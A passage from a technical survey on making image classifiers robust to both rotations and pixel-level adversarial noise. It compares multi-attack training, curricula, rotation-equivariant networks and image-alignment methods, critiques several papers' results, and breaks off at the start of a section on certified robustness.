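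That 91.4% is a best case, because it assumes that every digit misclassified under rotation is also misclassified under noise. If the failures didn't overlap at all, the figure would be 86.0% (91.4 + 94.6 − 100). The best trained network reaches only 83.8%, so the loss on MNIST is real. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a range from about 54% to 71%, which includes 65.7%. The mean accuracy is better evidence of a loss on CIFAR-10, because it doesn't depend on overlap and is about 4 points below the ideal. The size of that loss is uncertain because there were only 1,000 test images.

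The max-trained MNIST network is 89.6% accurate under noise and 85.6% under rotations and shifts. Only 7.6% of digits are classified correctly under exactly one of these attacks, and 8.6% are misclassified under both. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

### Attacks that mix rotation and noise

A network that resists noise and rotation separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh test this without giving the attacker a larger total budget. The attacker picks a fraction β, then uses β of the permitted rotation and shift and 1 − β of the permitted noise. With β = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this allows a rotation of 15°, shifts of 1.5 pixels and noise of 2/255.

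The mixed attack lowered the max-trained network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. By contrast, mixing two kinds of pixel noise was only slightly more harmful than letting the attacker choose between them, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%.

An example with a linear classifier helps explain the difference. Suppose it labels an image correctly by a margin of 10, full-strength noise removes 9 of that margin, and full rotation removes 8, so neither attack alone changes the label. Half-strength noise removes exactly half as much, 4.5. If rotation worked the same way, a mixture of both at half strength would remove 8.5 and leave the label unchanged. But a small rotation may already move an important feature out of place. If half the rotation removes 7, the mixture removes 11.5 and the label changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing rotation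 and noise is strictly stronger for certain linear classifiers on their toy data.

Engstrom and colleagues combined both attacks at full strength, adding PGD noise to rotated and shifted images. Accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone, which they take as evidence that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

Hsiung and colleagues train on such combinations. Their method, generalized adversarial training, applies noise, rotations of up to 10° and four kinds of colour and lighting change one after another to the same image. Training from scratch was unstable, so they started from networks already adversarially trained against pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under combined hue changes, rotation and noise from 18.8% to 36.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.1%. On ImageNet, accuracy under the same combination rose from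 9.2% to 18.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 62.4% to 60.0%.

Much of this gain seems to come from the colour changes. When the attacker used only rotation followed by noise on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 60.8% of the images that the new network had classified correctly, compared with 60.6% for the network with pixel adversarial training alone. The new network handled rotation well without noise. Adding rotation to an attack on hue and saturation lowered its accuracy only from 48.2% to 44.5%. It probably became more robust to rotation and less robust to noise, and Hsiung and colleagues also see signs of a trade-off between noise and the other changes.

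### Training on one kind, then the other

Training on the two kinds of change in sequence is simpler, but the second stage wipes out the robustness gained in the first. Kamath and colleagues tried both orders with VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack, ε = 8/255 | Random turn, ±180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel adversarial training | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| Rotation augmentation | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
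| Pixel, then rotation | 85.46% | 0.00% | 83.99% |
| Rotation, then pixel | 81.03% | 45.80% | 33.19% |

When a network is trained against pixel changes and rotations one after the other, in either order, it scores almost the same as a network that had only the second kind of training. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, give a mathematical account of why it happens. Let R be the average of the network's worst-case losses under two attacks, and let Δθ be the change in its weights during the second stage. The change in R is then at most about

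$$-\lVert\nabla R\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2,$$

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the second attack's loss, and λ measures how sharply R curves. The first term is the benefit of moving in a partly shared direction. The second is the harm from moving too far, and it grows with the square of the distance.

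For example, suppose the gradient of R has length 0.4, cos ψ is 0.5 and λ is 2. A move of 0.1 lowers R by at least 0.01, but after a move of 0.3, R could rise by up to 0.03 under the bound. The safe distance is 0.2, and it shrinks as the angle between the two attacks' gradients grows. Long training on one attack can easily exceed this distance. Wang and colleagues therefore switch attacks often, choosing each one by how much it has recently helped or harmed robustness to the others.

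### Raising the difficulty gradually

Kamath and colleagues avoid forgetting by training on both changes throughout. They rotate each image by a random angle, then compute PGD noise for the rotated image. Doing this at full difficulty from the start works poorly, so they use a curriculum that begins with easier examples. In one version, the network first trains on rotations of up to 120° and noise of up to 2/255. The limits then rise to 150° and 4/255, and later to 180° and 8/255. Each increase comes when they reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

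| Training with rotation and noise | Clean | Pixel attack, ε = 8/255 | Random turn, ±180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full difficulty throughout | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
| Only the angle range widens | 58.08% | 35.57% | 55.54% |
| Only the noise increases | 62.17% | 33.63% | 61.07% |
| Both increase | 64.96% | 36.01% | 61.41% |
| Both increase, after rotation augmentation | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

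Increasing the noise gradually accounts for most of the improvement in clean and random-rotation accuracy, while widening the angles contributes more to pixel robustness. A warm start, in which the network first trains on rotations without noise, improves all three a little further.

Training against both still lowers accuracy substantially. The best network in the table misclassifies 33% of unmodified images, compared with 7% for a standard VGG16. Its accuracy is also about 8 points lower under noise than that of the network trained only against pixel changes, and 21 points lower under random rotations than that of the network trained only against rotations.

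Most of the loss from combined training is in accuracy on clean images. Under noise, the network keeps about 56% of its clean accuracy (37.16/66.58), the same proportion as the pixel specialist (44.88/80.08). Under random rotation, it keeps 95%, against 99% for the rotation specialist. Such ratios can make a less accurate network look more robust than it is, but they suggest that combined training produces both kinds of robustness.

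Kamath and colleagues also tried starting with rotations of only up to 30°. The resulting network scored 38.63% under noise and 53.31% under random rotation, so the schedule can favour one kind of robustness over the other. They tested noise on upright images and rotation on images without noise. An attack combining the two would probably give lower scores.

### Rotating an image to remove the noise

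Rotation can also weaken a pixel attack. PGD matches its noise to the network's response at each pixel, and rotating the image afterward disturbs the match. In a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size w, perfectly matched noise of size ε changes the score by 3,072εw. If the rotation made the signs of the noise effectively random, the typical change would be √3072 εw, or about 55εw.

The effect in a real network is smaller. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues tested a network adversarially trained against pixel changes. Noise followed by rotation fooled it on 52.5% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 60.6% for rotation followed by noise. The attacker chose the rotation to cause errors in both cases, but when the rotation came second, it probably also undid some of the noise.

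This has led some researchers to propose rotation as a defence. Dang and Matsui (2019), in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, altered ten handwritten 1s so that a network read them as 8s. They then rotated each by up to 90° and picked the angle that worked best. For nine of the ten, the network again gave the correct digit a probability above 90%. In one example, a 39° turn raised the probability that an altered digit was a 1 from 0.22% to 99.3%. But the best angle ranged from 10° to 38° across the ten digits in their table, and a real system couldn't choose it this way without already knowing the right label.

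A more basic problem is that the attacker had not prepared for the rotation. An attacker who expects one can compute noise that raises the average loss over many rotated copies:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(T_i(x+\delta)),\, y\big),$$

where T₁ to Tₙ are different rotations. Such noise can survive a random turn, because it doesn't rely on one exact alignment. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, note that earlier researchers had already used attacks of this kind to break defences based on random transformations. Greater rotation invariance would not help this defence either, since an invariant network keeps its wrong label at every angle.

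Some newer defences still use small rotations. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) takes a network's features from several slightly shifted or rotated copies of an image, realigns them, and combines them. With rotated copies, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet was more accurate under PGD attack than with no defence. Shifted copies worked better at the stronger settings, partly because convolution makes features shift with the image but not rotate with it.

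Yao and colleagues use transformed copies of each image in training as well. Their network averages its predictions over several copies, and they train it on noise that worsens its predictions on all the copies at once. With cropped copies, accuracy under PGD rose from 93.2% to 95.7% on MNIST and from 92.75% to 93.85% on a simplified version of ImageNet. They report a gain of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10.

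Rotated copies gave similar results if the angles were small. With four copies rotated by up to 4°, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 54.4%, compared with a baseline reported as 47.3% in one table and 49.7% in another. Larger rotations, of up to 30°, had little effect. The noise has to work against all the copies together; in a test with cropped digits, training on separate noise for each copy gave almost no benefit. All these gains are in robustness to pixel changes. Yao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on rotated images.

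### Multi-attack training since 2025

Recent studies train against many more attacks but tend to leave out plain rotation. Wang and colleagues use 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, including blur, fog, elastic bending and a whirlpool distortion. They cite pixel noise and spatial changes (rotations and shifts) as a classic example of conflicting attacks, but rotation isn't one of the 21.

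The closest substitute for rotation in this work is StAdv, an attack that shifts parts of an image by small, smoothly varying amounts. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network trained only on ℓ∞ noise scored 58.39% under that noise and 43.49% under StAdv. A network trained only on StAdv scored 69.81% under StAdv and 1.45% under the noise. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training on pixel noise improved robustness to most of the other attacks, while training on most of those attacks reduced robustness to pixel noise. But training on pixel noise gives no such help with rotation, so results for StAdv are a poor guide to results for rotation.

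Xie and colleagues test whether separate parameters reduce the conflict. Their network predicts which family of attacks an image has undergone, then processes it with filters trained for that family. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 13.6% under ℓ∞ noise and 37.4% under an attack on colour. Of two earlier methods that share more of their parameters, one scored 25.5% under noise but 2.9% under the colour attack, and the other scored 4.7% and 30.3%. Separate filters therefore gave a better balance, although accuracy under noise was still only about half that of a model specialised for pixel changes. These tests don't include rotation either.

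### A true conflict or a limit of training

People can recognise a photograph that is both slightly tilted and faintly noisy, so the two kinds of robustness are compatible in principle for such images. Current networks and training methods might still be unable to achieve both. The impossibility theorems don't settle this because they rely on simplified data.

Some of the measured loss clearly comes from the training method. With the same architecture, Kamath and colleagues' warm-started curriculum improves on training at full difficulty by 4 points under noise, 9 points under rotation and 12 points on clean images. Since all three results improved, training at full difficulty had not reached the limit of what the network could do.

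Tramèr and Boneh note that rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images have black borders, so a simple program could send images with such borders to the rotation specialist and all others to the pixel specialist. Its mean accuracy under the two attacks would be 76.8%, compared with 73.0% for avg training. The loss in mean accuracy was therefore avoidable, although this program would be useless against a mixed attack because the rotation specialist has no pixel robustness.

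Tramèr and Boneh's networks also reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so they were large enough to fit both attacks. The failures appeared on new images. More training data might help, but Tramèr and Boneh offer the less hopeful explanation that the networks memorised the training images because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks.

Forgetting is weak evidence of a true conflict, because a network can lose one kind of robustness while learning another even if some setting of its weights would support both. Kamath and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that augmenting training data with a wider range of rotations reduces the average pixel change needed to fool a network, both for ordinary convolutional networks and for ones with built-in rotation equivariance, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But those networks had no pixel adversarial training, so nothing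 in their training discouraged them from relying on fragile features.

The losses look more like a limit of current training than a fixed limit on what a classifier can do, though some conflict may remain for networks of this size. Repeating the max and curriculum methods with much more data and larger networks would test this by showing whether the gap to the specialists closes. Nobody appears to have published such a test with rotations.

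## Networks designed to handle rotation

A designer can build rotation handling into a network instead of relying on training images to teach it. One approach gives the network rotated copies of its filters. Another estimates the image's angle and turns the image upright before classifying it. Both usually raise accuracy on rotated images, but in worst-case tests they mostly still benefit from rotated training images, and an ordinary network with good training can come close to one with rotated filters. The evidence that rotated filters also protect against pixel noise is weak.

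### Four copies of each filter

Cohen and Welling's design from 2016 is the group-equivariant convolutional network, or G-CNN. Its simplest version applies every filter at four angles. The vertical-edge filter described earlier scored 3 on an upright patch and 0 on the same patch after an anticlockwise quarter turn. Applying four turned copies of the filter gives four scores for each patch:

| Filter turned by | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
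|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright patch | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Patch turned by 90° | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The turned patch gets the same four scores, moved one place along. On a whole image, each copy of the filter produces its own feature map. If S_k is the map from the copy turned by k quarter turns, and T is a quarter turn, then

$$S_k(Tx) = T\,S_{k-1}(x),$$

where S₋₁ means S₃. Turning the image therefore turns every map and moves it to the next copy in the list. This makes the layer equivariant to quarter turns.

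Later layers have to preserve the pattern. Suppose a filter in the second layer detects a vertical edge with a horizontal edge to its left. After an anticlockwise quarter turn, this becomes a horizontal edge with a vertical edge below it, so the turned copy of the filter must take its input from different positions and different maps. Each later filter therefore has four slices of weights, one for each incoming map, and each quarter turn of the filter rotates the slices and moves them one place along.

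These layers keep track of orientation, so the network becomes invariant only at the end, when it takes the largest or the average value over the four orientations and all positions. In the example, the largest score is 3 for both patches.

A network can have turned filters and still lack this last step. The G-CNN that Kamath and colleagues describe for MNIST pools over neighbouring positions but not over orientations. It then passes the pooled maps to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each position and orientation. That layer could use only the 0° map, and the network would then give the upright patch a 3 and the turned patch a 0. Networks of this kind need rotated training images even to become invariant to quarter turns.

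Rotated copies of a filter share its weights, so they add computation but need not add parameters. An ordinary layer with 32 filters and 32 incoming maps has 32 × 32 = 1,024 small grids of weights. A G-CNN layer with 16 filters and 16 groups of four incoming maps also has 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024, but it does four times as much computation because it applies each filter at four angles.

### Why a 17° turn is different

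A quarter turn moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel, and every weight of a square filter onto another weight, so the equation above holds exactly, without interpolation. Strided layers, which skip positions, can still break it. In a row of eight pixels, a stride of 2 keeps pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, but after a half turn it keeps what were pixels 8, 6, 4 and 2. With seven pixels, the layer keeps the same four pixels in reverse order, so the problem doesn't arise.

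When an edge is turned by 17°, the nearest copy of the filter is 17° off, and when it is turned by 45°, the nearest is 45° off. The G-CNN still guarantees that an image turned by 17° gets the same label as one turned by 107°, 197° or 287°, so its accuracy curve repeats every 90°. The design doesn't guarantee anything about the shape of the curve within each 90° range.

The usual worst-case test rotates images by up to 30° either way. The only multiple of 90° in that range is 0°, so exact invariance to quarter turns guarantees nothing about the rotated images in the test, and any benefit there has to come from what the network learns.

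Rotated copies of each filter at every 10° would put every edge within 5° of a match, but this takes 36 copies, and a 3×3 filter turned by 10° no longer lines up with the pixel grid. *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (Tuggener, Stadelmann and Schmidhuber, 2023) notes that memory use grows in proportion to the number of angles, which limits such networks in practice.

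### Steerable filters

A steerable filter avoids storing a copy for every angle, because a few fixed filters are enough to compute its response at any angle. Suppose one filter measures how quickly brightness rises to the right and another how quickly it rises upwards. If they give 3 and 4, the slope in direction θ is

$$3\cos\theta + 4\sin\theta,$$

which reaches its maximum of 5 at 53°. If the image turns anticlockwise by 17°, the maximum is still 5 but occurs at 70°. The size of the response is invariant to every angle, and its direction records the orientation.

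Harmonic networks extend this idea to more complicated patterns. Their filters have the form R(r)e^{imφ}, where r and φ are the distance and direction from the filter's centre and m is a whole number. Turning the patch by θ multiplies the response by e^{imθ}, which changes its phase but not its size. This is exact for a continuous image but only approximate for a small grid of pixels, which samples the circular pattern roughly.

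The finer equivariance has not reliably helped. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared a harmonic network, a four-angle G-CNN with mirrored copies, and an ordinary network on MNIST, all with about 34,000 weights. They rotated digits by up to 10° in steps of 1° and counted how often a rotation changed a correct prediction. The average was 4.8% for the harmonic network, 1.2% for the ordinary one and 0.9% for the G-CNN. When they shifted digits by up to 3 pixels instead, the averages were 17.6%, 2.6% and 1.4%, in the same order. They couldn't train a harmonic network to a competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10.

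The ranking changes when images are rotated by random angles over the full circle. On rotated MNIST, Tuggener and colleagues list accuracies of 98.3% for a harmonic network, 97.7% for a G-CNN, and 97.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on rotated digits. The best two designs reach 98.8% and 98.9%. One of them runs several rotated copies of the image through the same network and keeps the strongest response for each feature. The figures for the specialised designs appear to come from their original papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point may reflect differences in training. Classifying digits is also too easy a task to distinguish these methods well.

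### Learning to turn the image upright

A spatial transformer network takes the second approach. A small network predicts the parameters of a transformation, such as an angle and a shift, from the image. The model applies this transformation to the image with bilinear interpolation and passes the result to a classifier. Because the interpolated pixel values vary smoothly with the angle, the classification loss can train both parts together without angle labels.

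The drawback is that the small network learns to undo rotations only if the training images are rotated. On SVHN, the collection of house numbers, Yang and colleagues trained a spatial transformer with and without random rotations. They also tested an equivariant transformer, which first maps the image to coordinates in which a rotation becomes a shift, so that ordinary convolution can handle it. The scores below are worst-case accuracies for rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels:

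| Network | Without rotated training | With rotated training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 18.85% | 82.60% |
| Spatial transformer | 36.68% | 79.28% |
| Equivariant transformer | 13.15% | 84.21% |
| G-CNN | 25.12% | 84.9% |

Training on rotated images matters far more than the choice of network. An ordinary ResNet trained with random rotations and an invariance penalty scores 90.69%, higher than any of these networks designed to handle rotation.

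### Aligning an image without training

Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, replace the learned part with a fixed rule. The brightness gradient at each point of an image is an arrow pointing the way the image brightens fastest. Their program blurs the image slightly, averages these arrows around two circles, and turns the image until the average arrow points up. Rotating the input by an extra 17° rotates the average arrow by 17° too, so the program turns the image back by 17° more. The classifier therefore receives the same image at every angle, apart from interpolation errors.

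The rule works poorly when the average arrow is short. If interpolation adds an error of length 1, an average arrow of length 10 changes direction by at most 6°, but one of length 2 can change by up to 30°. On a perfectly symmetrical image, the arrows cancel out and the direction is undefined.

The rule puts the brighter side at the top, which doesn't necessarily leave the object upright. A white dog and a black dog in the same pose may end up at different angles. The classifier can therefore no longer rely on photographs normally being upright, much as with rotation augmentation.

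Gandikota and colleagues tested all this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, turning every image through the full circle in steps of 1°. The last column below gives the share of correct upright labels that survive every angle:

| Training | Clean | Average angle | Worst angle | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.98% | 40.06% | 1.31% | 1% |
| Rotation augmentation | 85.54% | 75.99% | 44.71% | 52% |
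| Worst-of-10 | 69.32% | 68.54% | 50.21% | 72% |
| Alignment | 87.99% | 84.12% | 68.60% | 78% |
| Alignment and augmentation | 85.40% | 81.82% | 71.09% | 83% |

Alignment alone beats worst-of-10 training by 18 percentage points of accuracy at the worst angle and by almost 19 on clean images. Worst-of-10 training lowered the clean accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only about one point with rotations of up to 30°, but it lowers clean accuracy by 25 points here, where rotations cover the full circle. Adding an invariance penalty raises worst-case accuracy only to 51% or 52%.

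Alignment lowers the classifier's clean accuracy by 6 points. On photographs of skin lesions, which have no natural upright position, alignment with augmentation lowers clean accuracy only from 93.82% to 93.41% and raises worst-case accuracy from 82.52% to 88.55%.

If the alignment were perfect, the worst-case and clean accuracies would be equal. Interpolation seems to cause much of the remaining gap. The network trained with alignment alone scores 74.49% at the worst angle when the test images are rotated with bicubic interpolation, which blends a wider area than bilinear, but only 34.57% with nearest-neighbour. Combining alignment with training on images rotated with all three kinds of interpolation raises the worst-case accuracy under bilinear interpolation to 75.29%. Gandikota and colleagues note that a photograph of a tilted object is sampled onto the pixel grid only once, so tests with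 digital rotation may exaggerate this problem.

Adding alignment to a network already trained with rotation augmentation also works, though less well. In the same test, it raised worst-case accuracy from 44.71% to 52.18% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.54% to 79.26%.

### Predicting the angle

Tuggener and colleagues estimate the angle with a trained network and aim for the true upright position. They call the method artificial mental rotation, after the finding that people take longer to match two objects the further one is turned from the other. It works as follows:

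1. Train a classifier on upright images, then freeze its weights.
2. Attach a small module that reads the classifier's features at several depths and chooses one of 360 angles.
3. Turn upright training images by random angles, and train the module to recover them.
4. For a new image, predict the angle, turn the image back by that amount, and run the classifier again.

On ImageNet, with everything outside a central circle blacked out, three ResNets averaged:

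| Method | Upright | Average over all angles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.6% | 50.7% |
| Rotation augmentation | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| Artificial mental rotation | 72.8% | 73.3% |

The angle module is 7 percentage points more accurate than augmentation on rotated images and 5 points more accurate on upright ones. Its overall accuracy exceeds that of standard training once about 7.5% of images are rotated, compared with 30% for augmentation. Across nine networks, including a vision transformer, accuracy on rotated images was 71.6% with the angle module and 64.0% with augmentation.

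The advantage may be smaller against a stronger baseline. Augmentation gave the classifier more to learn in the same number of passes through the data, and Tuggener and colleagues show that it slowed learning. The vision transformer was affected most, reaching only 50.3% on rotated images. The method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), which also turns images upright, performed almost the same as augmented training.

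A network trained on digitally rotated images might detect the angle from traces left by the rotation software, as some of Woehrer's networks did with JPEG blocks. To test for this, Tuggener and colleagues printed seven ImageNet pictures and photographed each one as they turned the paper in steps of 30°. A ResNet-50 classified 57% of the 84 photographs correctly without the angle module and 96% with it. The sample is small, but such a large gain is hard to explain by software traces.

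Qiu and colleagues' tests with linear probes suggest that recent encoders contain plenty of information about the angle of rotation. The probes had an easier task than predicting the angle of a photograph, because they also had the features of the unrotated character. But a module that corrects rotation before classification doesn't have to be exact. If its errors stay within 5°, the classifier only has to handle rotations of up to 5°.

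Tuggener and colleagues' accuracy curves are nearly flat on ImageNet, but they show averages at each angle, so the method's worst-case accuracy is unknown.

### Harm to upright images

Any method that rotates images can also rotate one that is already upright, and the ResNets lost 1.8 points on upright ImageNet pictures because of this. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, some of the larger networks did worse near 0° (upright) than at other angles.

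Tuggener and colleagues suspect that a large network trained on a small, uniform collection learns filters that keep only what it needs to tell cars apart. Its features for an upright car would then contain too little information about the angle for the module to use. The results for different network sizes fit this explanation. Under standard training, ResNet-152 is more accurate than ResNet-18 on upright images (88.6% against 85.4%), but with the angle module, ResNet-18 is more accurate averaged over all angles (81.2% against 73.7%). The dip near 0° also almost disappears with ResNet-18.

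Searching over angles for the most confident prediction can also harm accuracy on upright images, as it did with the convolutional model trees, because each added angle is another chance for a wrong label to receive the highest confidence. If each of 36 wrong angles independently had a 1% chance of producing a more confident wrong answer, the search would fail on about 30% of images. Real errors are not independent, so the actual figure would probably be lower. The search still needs a classifier that is reliably less confident about turned images.

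### Worst-case tests of turned filters

Yang and colleagues tested a G-CNN on CIFAR-10 using the same worst-case grid as for their other networks. Their G-CNN has mirrored as well as rotated copies of each filter, eight in all.

| Network | Training | Clean | Worst case | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 10% |
| G-CNN | Standard | 93.39% | 16.85% | 18% |
| ResNet | Augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 65% |
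| G-CNN | Augmentation | 93.08% | 71.64% | 77% |
| ResNet | Augmentation with penalty | 89.33% | 73.50% | 82% |
| ResNet | Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 86% |

Without rotated training images, the G-CNN misclassifies five images in six, as expected, since its guarantee covers none of the rotations in the test. When trained on rotated images, it beats the ordinary ResNet by 13 points, perhaps because each example of an edge at 20° also trains the copies that detect edges at 110°, 200° and 290°. The G-CNN also has 44 layers to the ResNet's 32, so part of the gain may come from its depth rather than its filters.

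Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks with a penalty match or outperform specialised ones. That is true of worst-case accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the augmented G-CNN is nearly 4 points more accurate on clean images than the ResNet with augmentation and the penalty. Someone who cares about both measures might prefer the G-CNN. A designer could also train a G-CNN with the penalty, a combination Yang and colleagues left for future work.

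Dumont and colleagues found a larger benefit in networks trained without rotated images. On CIFAR-10, rotations of at most 10° changed an ordinary ResNet's correct predictions 77.9% of the time on average, and a G-CNN's 52.1% of the time. The ResNet's failure rate looks surprisingly high, since Engstrom and colleagues' network still classified 75% of images correctly under random rotations of up to 30°.

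When Dumont and colleagues combined turns and shifts, the ordinary network's labels changed 88.4% of the time, yet every bird kept its label under at least 80% of the transformations. They take this to mean that the network learned nearly invariant features only for birds. But a network that labelled every altered image "bird" would show the same pattern, with a failure rate of about 90%. The way they prepared the altered images may have led the network to assign most of them to one class. If so, the drop from 77.9% to 52.1% would be weak evidence about the effect of rotation.

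Their ImageNet result is less dramatic and more believable. They tested an oriented response network, whose filters rotate as they are applied. Rotating images by up to 10° changed 5.4% of its correct predictions, compared with 6.5% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Shifting images changed 4.3%, slightly more than the ResNet-18's 3.4%.

### Do turned filters protect against pixel noise?

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports that they do. Its main example is a ten-layer G-CNN for CIFAR-10 in which every convolution uses four turned copies. Without any adversarial training, this network is almost as accurate under PGD as an ordinary network with pixel adversarial training:

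| ε, as a share of the pixel range | Adversarially trained network | G-CNN, no adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.0% | 64.96% |
| 0.02 | 60.4% | 58.87% |
| 0.03 | 54.0% | 52.37% |
| 0.05 | 42.1% | 37.80% |

An ε of 0.03 is 7.65 levels out of 255, close to the usual limit of 8. Kamath and colleagues' standard VGG16 scored 0.05% at 8/255. If the G-CNN's 52% is real, changing the filters achieves most of what adversarial training does, without computing attacks during training.

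Kamath and colleagues got much less encouraging results. Both their G-CNNs and their ordinary networks became easier to fool with pixel noise as the range of rotations in training widened. On MNIST, for instance, an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 fell from about 65% when it was trained without rotations to 20% when it was trained on rotations across the full circle.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* compares G-CNNs with ordinary networks, while Kamath and colleagues mainly compare G-CNNs trained on different ranges of rotation. So rotated filters could in principle improve adversarial robustness even if training on rotated images reduces it. Training on a wide range of rotations also lowers clean accuracy, which may explain part of that reduction.

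The two papers also differ in how fully they describe the attack. Kamath and colleagues use 10 PGD steps of 2 levels each, from a random start. Using up to 100 steps on two adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy by less than 2 points more, so the shorter attack is nearly as strong on those networks. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* doesn't appear to state the number or size of its steps. These details matter a lot because three steps of one level, for example, could change a pixel by only 3 levels from its starting value, even with a limit of 7.65.

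The paper's baseline suggests that the attack was fairly weak. This adversarially trained network scores 54.0% at a perturbation limit of 7.65 levels. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% at 8 levels under a 20-step attack, and Kamath and colleagues' VGG16 scored 44.88%. Judging by how quickly the baseline's accuracy falls as ε increases, the slightly smaller limit explains less than one point of the difference. Better training and a weaker attack could each explain some of the rest.

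Even a long PGD attack can fail if the gradient provides little useful information, as happened with gradient searches over angles. An adversarially trained network is exposed to PGD attacks throughout training, which gives some reason to trust its score. A network trained without them needs further checks, such as many random restarts and attacks that use no gradients.

Other results in the paper make it doubtful that rotation symmetry is the cause:

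- Two of the other designs, which also contain turned filters, had almost no accuracy under PGD at the higher settings. Turned filters alone are therefore not enough.
- On CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.01, adding a branch with turned filters raised accuracy under PGD from 2.49% to 24.72%. A branch that handles changes of scale instead, with no turned filters, raised it to 21.34%. Most of the gain may come from something the two branches share, such as having a second path through the first layer.
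- The design with both branches was the most robust of the five main designs on normal images. On images with blur, fog and other common defects, however, it averaged 2.95% at ε = 0.01, below the ordinary network's 7.28%.

Dumont and colleagues also attacked their rotation-equivariant networks with pixel noise, using the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The attacks fooled the networks in almost all cases. The DeepFool result is hard to interpret because the method has no fixed limit on the size of the changes, and the paper doesn't report how large they were. The success of the one-step attack counts against the idea that rotated filters give strong protection, since such attacks are usually weaker than PGD, but the paper doesn't report the size of those changes either.

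### The gradient argument

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* also offers a mathematical explanation. Let the margin m(x) be the correct class's score minus a rival's. If L is the largest gradient of m near x, measured in the appropriate norm, then no pixel change smaller than m(x)/L can raise the rival's score above the correct class's. A network is therefore more robust if its margins are larger or its gradients smaller.

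The paper's first theorem shows that, in an equivariant network, the gradient has the same size on an image and on its turned copies:

$$\lVert \nabla m(Tx) \rVert = \lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert .$$

This is correct for quarter turns, but it doesn't make the gradient small. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points, and changing every pixel by one level can reduce the lead by 4. Half a level is then enough to change the label. The theorem implies that half a level is also enough after a quarter turn, so the network is equally fragile at all four angles, as the exact-invariance argument of Kamath and colleagues would suggest.

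The second theorem splits a pixel change into a part that moves the image towards its rotated versions and a part that doesn't, and states that the gradient changes much less in response to the first part than to the second. But for a G-CNN with four angles, the rotated versions of an image are only four separate points. No small change can move along them, so every small change belongs entirely to the second part. Even with continuous rotation, the rotated versions form a one-dimensional curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and PGD can change the image in all the other directions.

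According to the proof, equivariance "offers no constraint on the variation of the gradient" for changes that move an image away from its rotated versions. A pixel attacker uses these changes, so the theorem, if anything, describes where the network remains weak. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that equivariance reduces sensitivity to them.

There is a better argument that averaging over orientations makes a network modestly more robust. If a network averages its scores over four orientations, its gradient is the average of four gradients. If these were unrelated and equally long, their average would be half as long, and an attacker would need about twice the change to overcome the same margin. The G-CNN at 8 levels would then perform like an ordinary network at 4. But the accuracy of Kamath and colleagues' VGG16 trained on turns of up to 60° had already fallen to somewhat more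 than 10% at 2 levels, so a factor of two probably can't explain the G-CNN's 52%. The paper's code is public, so anyone could rerun the test with a longer PGD attack, random restarts and an attack that uses no gradients.

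## Proofs that a prediction holds over a range of angles

Even a fine grid search can miss an angle that changes the label if that angle lies between the ones tested. A certificate rules this out because it is a proof, for one image and one network, that no angle in a stated range changes the label.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The proof can fail even when the network is correct at every angle in the range, because the proof method may be too crude. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, while searching for angles that cause errors gives an upper bound.

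### Limits on every pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a program called DeepG, which works as follows:

1. Split the range of angles into short intervals, for example 60 intervals of 1° for turns of up to 30° either way.
2. For each interval, compute limits on every pixel's value that hold at all angles in the interval.
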